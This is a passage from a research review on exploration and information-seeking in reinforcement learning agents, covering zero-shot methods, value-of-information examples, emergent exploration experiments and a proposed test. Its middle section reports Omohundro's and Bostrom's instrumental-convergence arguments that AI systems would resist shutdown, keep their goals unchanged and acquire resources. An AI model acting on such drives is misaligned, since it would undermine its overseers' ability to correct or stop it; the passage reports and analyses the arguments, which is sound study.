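Di Ventura and colleagues trace errors to three sources: choosing the wrong policy, describing the reward badly and learning imperfectly. They measured the error from each source for three compositional methods in a grid of four rooms with 104 states. Changing the method or the size of the representation mostly moved the error from one source to another, and the total remained similar.

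These zero-shot results all concern the second demand, solving every reward, and assume the data is already available. Touati and Ollivier state that their method doesn't solve exploration, and *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the quality of the representation depends on how well the data covers the environment. The bounds by Jin and colleagues concern the first demand. In a small environment, an agent can meet both demands by exploring as they describe and then planning for each reward, but because it has to plan, it isn't zero-shot in the strict sense.

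When LEXA could not run on request in the earlier experiments, it failed the second demand, not the first. In large environments, neither the bounds nor the zero-shot theorems guarantee that an agent will meet both demands. Di Ventura and colleagues observe that most recent zero-shot research trains agents on fixed datasets, and they suggest that an agent use what it has already learned about solving rewards to decide where to explore next.

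## Whether this exploration is a drive for information that holds for any goal

An agent that explores before it has a reward, and can then serve any reward, may seem to have a general appetite for information. That conclusion mixes up three claims, which need different evidence:

- **The agent's training contained no external reward.** Anyone can check this by reading the training procedure, though it has to be read closely. Go-Explore's search looks free of the score until one notices how the archive chooses between two routes to the same cell.
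- **The exploration helps with every later reward.** This needs a proof, or at least tests on goals that somebody chose without looking at the agent's goal space. Taken literally, the claim is false for some rewards, because an agent rewarded for standing still doesn't need to know the rest of the maze.
- **The trained agent seeks information even when the information doesn't help its current goal.** To test this, researchers have to give a trained agent a goal, offer it information that is useless for that goal, and see whether it pays to get it.

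Only the last claim describes a drive for information that holds for any goal, and it doesn't follow from the other two. The algorithm by Jin and colleagues explores without a reward to prepare for any reward it might be given, but once it receives one, it computes the best policy for that reward and doesn't need to explore further. Conversely, an agent trained only on external rewards might finish training with a habit of looking at things that don't matter.

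### Information as a means

The best-known argument that very different agents would all seek information comes from writing about the risks of advanced AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being turned off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal.

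Omohundro's list has no separate drive for information, and the closest is a drive for a system to model itself. A system that improves its own code will perform better from then on, but if it changes its goals by mistake, it will work against its present goals from then on, so it has a strong reason to understand itself before changing anything.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His five categories of such aims are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Information comes under cognitive enhancement. Better decisions make an agent more likely to reach its goals, and information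 can improve decisions, so agents will tend to value many kinds of it as a means.

Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to seek knowledge that is useless to it, because it may not value knowledge for its own sake. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and one that has to give up time or storage for knowledge may prefer to have less. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He also dislikes the word "drive", since people have good reasons to fill in their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive.

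So the argument predicts that agents with many different goals will gather information when it is useful to them, but not that they will gather it even when it isn't useful, as a goal-independent drive would require.

### What a look in a box is worth

The standard measure of how useful information is, which Bostrom gives in a footnote, is

value of information = (expected result of the best decision with it) − (expected result of the best decision without it)

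The value of information is never negative, and it is zero for information that will never change a decision. Bostrom notes that the formula assumes knowledge has no value in itself and that other agents can't see what the agent knows.

Suppose a reward of 1 is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and an agent may enter only one. A box in the hall contains a note identifying the right room, and opening the box reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent whose goal is the reward in the room gets 0.5 on average by guessing and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 by reading the note first, so reading it raises the agent's average reward by 0.4. For an agent rewarded for standing still, the note is useless, and opening the box lowers its reward by 0.1.

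Now take an agent that earns 1 for every bit of information it gains. The note resolves a choice between two equally likely rooms, which is one bit, so the agent makes a profit of 0.9 by looking. It makes the same profit if neither room contains anything it wants. The table also shows what happens if the agents already have some idea where the reward is:

| What the agent knows beforehand | Information in the note | Value to the reward seeker | Value to the agent that stands still | Value to the agent paid per bit |
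|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rooms equally likely | 1 bit | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| One room 90% likely | 0.47 bits | 0 | −0.10 | 0.37 |
| One room 99% likely | 0.08 bits | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

Whether the reward seeker benefits from looking in the box depends on its situation as well as its goal. If it could try both rooms without penalty, it would find the reward without the note, and looking would be worth −0.1 to it too. The agent rewarded for each bit of information would still look, and it would look just as readily into a box that showed the result of a coin toss.

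A curious agent, like the agent rewarded for each bit of information, seeks information for its own sake. Its exploration therefore doesn't confirm the instrumental-convergence argument, which concerns agents that seek information as a means to some other goal.

Behaviour alone may not distinguish the two, however, because easily obtained information is rarely completely useless. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them repeatedly in case it had made a mistake. Suppose it puts the chance of an error at 1%, and each count cuts this to a tenth. The next count is worth 0.009, the one after that 0.0009, and the value never reaches zero. If counting carries no penalty and the agent has nothing better to do, it never stops. If each count carries a penalty of 0.001, it counts once more and stops. An agent that seeks information only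 as a means can therefore look insatiable when gathering it carries no penalty.

### What trained policies have a reason to do

Several agents in earlier experiments explored only during training. The policies that people test, such as LEXA's achiever and Go-Explore's final policy, had no incentive during training to open a box whose contents didn't help, and they never practised searching for an unknown goal.

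ULEE's policy explores when people use it, but Pappalardo rewarded it only for reaching goals, so it is a small, working example of an agent seeking information as a means to a goal. Unlike Bostrom's imagined agents, it learned to search because searching helped during training, and it need not calculate the value of searching.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested when this kind of training produces exploration. They proposed three conditions: tasks repeat, so information stays useful; the agent remembers earlier episodes; and training credits actions for rewards that arrive much later.

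An invented example shows why repetition matters. One slot machine always pays 0.6, and another pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, with equal probability. With a single play, the known machine is better because the unknown one pays 0.5 on average. With two plays, trying the unknown machine first pays 1.3 on average, because the agent can switch if it gets nothing, while playing the known machine twice pays 1.2. Over 30 plays, trying the unknown machine first pays 23.7 on average, compared with 18 for staying with the known one.

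Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to choose among three slot machines with unknown odds. The odds stayed the same for *n* episodes on average, then changed. The only reward was the payout. They scaled the scores so that 0 means choosing at random and 1 means always knowing the best machine. For comparison, they used Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best. They also trained agents in Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid and a goal to find:

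| Average episodes before the task changes | Slot machines, trained agent | Slot machines, Thompson sampling | Frozen Lake, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

The agent's score also depended on how much of its recent experience it could see. With the slot machines, it still scored 0.55 when it could see only its last 64 tokens, but about zero with 32. In Frozen Lake, where episodes are longer, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.12 when its memory shrank from 1,024 tokens to 256.

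Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration can emerge from reward alone, and that it vanishes if tasks don't repeat or the agent has no memory. They have good evidence that it can emerge, but it is harder to establish from their scores that it vanishes, because they measure exploration mainly by reward. When the task changes after every episode, nothing the agent learns in one episode can help it in the next. Thompson sampling also scored about zero there, although it explores by design. An agent that had stopped seeking information could therefore get the same score as one that kept seeking it in vain.

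Surprisingly, when Rentschler and Roberts trained an agent to maximize reward only in the current episode, it explored the slot machines about as successfully as when later rewards also counted. Its choices were close to random at first and became more consistent as it gained experience, and they attribute this to an effect resembling Thompson sampling. In Frozen Lake, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. So an agent may gather useful information because its choices vary while it is uncertain, even if training didn't reward it for the later benefits.

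Training can also fail to produce exploration that would help the agent. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) added a small penalty for exploratory actions. Although the agent could avoid the penalty and the best strategy stayed the same, the policies settled in suboptimal states. Adding either of two exploration bonuses fixed this.

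The box example suggests how such a failure could happen. An agent that looks in the box gets 0.9 only if it has learned to read the note. If it looks and then picks a room at random, it gets 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would get without looking. Early in training, it may learn to leave the box alone before it learns how to use the note. Instrumental convergence is an argument about what agents have reason to do, and a trained network may not do what it has reason to do.

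### Exploration from a single goal

ULEE and the slot-machine agents practised many tasks, but Liu and colleagues gave their agent a single goal and no rewards. They expected it to fail because it would have no information about how to reach the goal before its first success, and nothing in the algorithm was designed to make it explore.

The agent learns two functions that output lists of numbers. One, φ, encodes a state together with an action, and the other, ψ, encodes a state that might come later. Training makes φ and ψ similar when the later state actually followed and dissimilar when the pair was matched at random. The policy chooses actions to make φ as similar as possible to the goal's ψ. It also trains with other states as goals, but the agent always collects data while pursuing the one hard goal.

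Random actions never achieved the robot goals in 600,000 attempts per task. The agent first put a lid on a box after an average of 3,197 attempts, and a peg in a hole after 15,895. It did better than the same algorithm did when practising on a range of easy and hard goals that people had designed. Along the way, it did things with no obvious connection to its goal, such as flipping the lid over or pushing a block far away, which an observer could easily have taken for curiosity.

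*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, which shares two of its authors with that study, explains much of this behaviour. It proves that, under an assumption about how well training aligns the encodings, the policy maximises

Σ γ^t · ψ(s_t) · ψ(g)

where s_t is the state at step *t* and *g* is the goal. In other words, the agent earns an implicit reward for being in states that resemble the goal in its own encoding.

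At the start of training, the agent's encodings are all nearly the same, so every place resembles the goal. Suppose four rooms each have a similarity of 0.9 to the goal. The agent searches the first room without finding the goal, and training lowers that room's similarity to 0.1, because the part of the encoding that all the states share doesn't help tell them apart. The other three rooms now have a higher similarity than the first, so the agent moves on. Once it finds the goal, the encodings of the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal's, and the agent starts to follow that path reliably.

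The researchers reproduced this without a neural network in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks. Before its first success, the agent most often visited the states least similar to the goal, and afterwards it most often visited the most similar ones. When the researchers replaced the lists of numbers with a separate stored score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The exploration therefore seems to depend on the compact encoding that the lists provide.

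Other interventions show that the agent is drawn to places encoded like the goal rather than to information. The researchers gave one patch of a maze a fixed encoding identical to the goal's. The agent visited the patch often and made detours through it even on successful trips to the real goal. An agent looking for information would have had little reason to keep going back. When the researchers gave a whole room the opposite encoding, the agent avoided it.

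Exploration also slowed as the agent became reliable at reaching the goal. Liu and colleagues counted the different positions the agent had moved the object to, and the count levelled off. One would expect this if exploration serves the goal, but all the measurements come from training on that one goal.

The results are less clear when the goal is impossible. In a maze, the agent trained by Liu and colleagues headed for the unreachable goal and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored. In the simplified version without a neural network, an agent with an imaginary goal eventually reached all four rooms and ruled each one out. Gathering so much information that could never help it can look just like a drive for information, but the agent did so only because its encoding kept directing it to new places where the goal might be.

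### When the intrinsic reward runs out

Agents rewarded for gaining information tend to lose that reward as they learn, although they should be the most persistent explorers. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) compares such agents with young zebrafish. In the original experiment, neuroscientists held a fish's head still and showed it a moving pattern that simulated drifting backwards, however hard the fish swam. The fish alternated between swimming and giving up in a stable rhythm.

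Keller, Tornell and colleagues put a simulated swimmer with five joints in the same situation and trained it with each of four standard intrinsic rewards: ICM, RND, ensemble disagreement and a version of learning progress. None of the rewards produced the fish's rhythm. The agents tried various strategies at first, then settled into swimming constantly or not at all. The final version of the study, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, states more generally that existing rewards of this kind "do not converge to an exploratory policy".

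In an open world, a curious agent moves somewhere new when its curiosity reward fades, but a swimmer with its head fixed cannot, and it soon has little left to learn. The experiments also included a small penalty for effort, which would favour doing nothing once the curiosity reward had gone.

The researchers' alternative, 3M-Progress, compares two world models. One was trained in an ordinary environment and then frozen, and the other keeps learning in the current one. The reward is

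r = |average recent mismatch − mismatch now|

where the mismatch is the difference between the two models' predictions. Suppose the mismatch is 1 while the agent swims, because swimming should move it forward and doesn't, and 0 while it rests. After a long swim, the average is close to 1, so resting brings a reward of almost 1. After a long rest, the average is close to 0, so swimming brings the reward. Because one model is frozen, the mismatch doesn't disappear with learning, and the agent keeps switching. Its swimming matched the fish's much better than the other agents' did, and its internal activity accounted for nearly all of the explainable variation in the fish's recorded brain activity.

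This success came from no longer using information as the reward. The agent can keep switching between swimming and resting long after it has nothing left to learn about the situation. The designers also chose the environment the frozen model learned from, in which the agent swam back to its position and then rested. The study is good evidence that common intrinsic rewards don't produce lasting exploration in such a confined situation, but weak evidence about worlds with more to discover.

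A later study, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026), tested which effects of an intrinsic reward remain after learning stops. The researchers trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 intrinsic rewards. Every tenth of a second, the policy picked one of seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming. After 50 million decisions in arenas with obstacles and smells, the researchers froze the policies and put the fly on a floating ball in the dark, a setup in which real flies had walked spontaneously.

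Nine of the 20 policies never turned, or turned in only one direction. Real flies turn both ways, and each has its own bias to the left or right. DIAYN, the skill-discovery method, came closest to reproducing this variety, and each of its nine test runs used a different skill. Its internal activity 8 to 15 seconds before a turn predicted the turn's direction 82% of the time, compared with 67% for activity in one region of the flies' brains.

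So a policy can keep moving in varied ways after its reward has gone. But an agent can turn without seeking information, and a fly on a ball in the dark, with its simulated sight and smell switched off, has little to find out. DIAYN also rewards an agent for making its skills distinguishable, so a lasting preference for left or right turns may only serve to tell the skills apart. The poor results of other policies are equally hard to interpret, because those policies had learned to act with senses that the test removed.

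### How to test for useless information-seeking

None of these experiments tested whether a trained agent would give up reward for information that couldn't help it. The box could be adapted to test this. Researchers would train an agent on many external goals, only some of which the note helps with. They would then give it new goals of both kinds and vary how much reward it loses by looking. The most reward the agent gives up to see a useless note would measure how much it values information apart from its goal.

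The test would need several controls. A second box with a blank note would show whether the agent opens boxes to read the notes or just to open them. The agent would also have to know that the note was useless. Otherwise, it might give something up to read the note because it thought the note could help, like the agent that searched four rooms for an imaginary goal. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with very different goals, since a habit that appeared with only one goal wouldn't be independent of the goal.

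The result would depend heavily on the training. If looking had helped with every training goal, the agent might look every time out of habit, even when its new goal was to stand still. Training on goals where looking only hurts performance should weaken that habit. ULEE's policy would be a good candidate for having the habit, because every goal it practised was unknown at the start and had to be found. Pappalardo's scores show that the policy got better at returning to goals it had found, but not whether it kept inspecting places that no longer mattered.

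A bonus for exploration is a different case, because the agent's designers know about it. MetaBFM, the agent whose novelty bonus users can adjust, should give something up to get useless notes when the bonus is high and stop when it is zero. If an agent kept doing this across many goals without any such bonus, that would be much stronger evidence of a drive that its designers didn't build in.

Experiments on animals suggest one more control. Kutscher and colleagues cite studies in which mice sought out highly variable sights or sounds, and kept seeking them as much or even more once they were familiar. By then there was presumably little left to learn, so the mice may have liked variety more than information. An agent that opened the box every time might also prefer variety. Researchers could test this by offering it a choice between a dull note it hadn't read and a colourful one it had.
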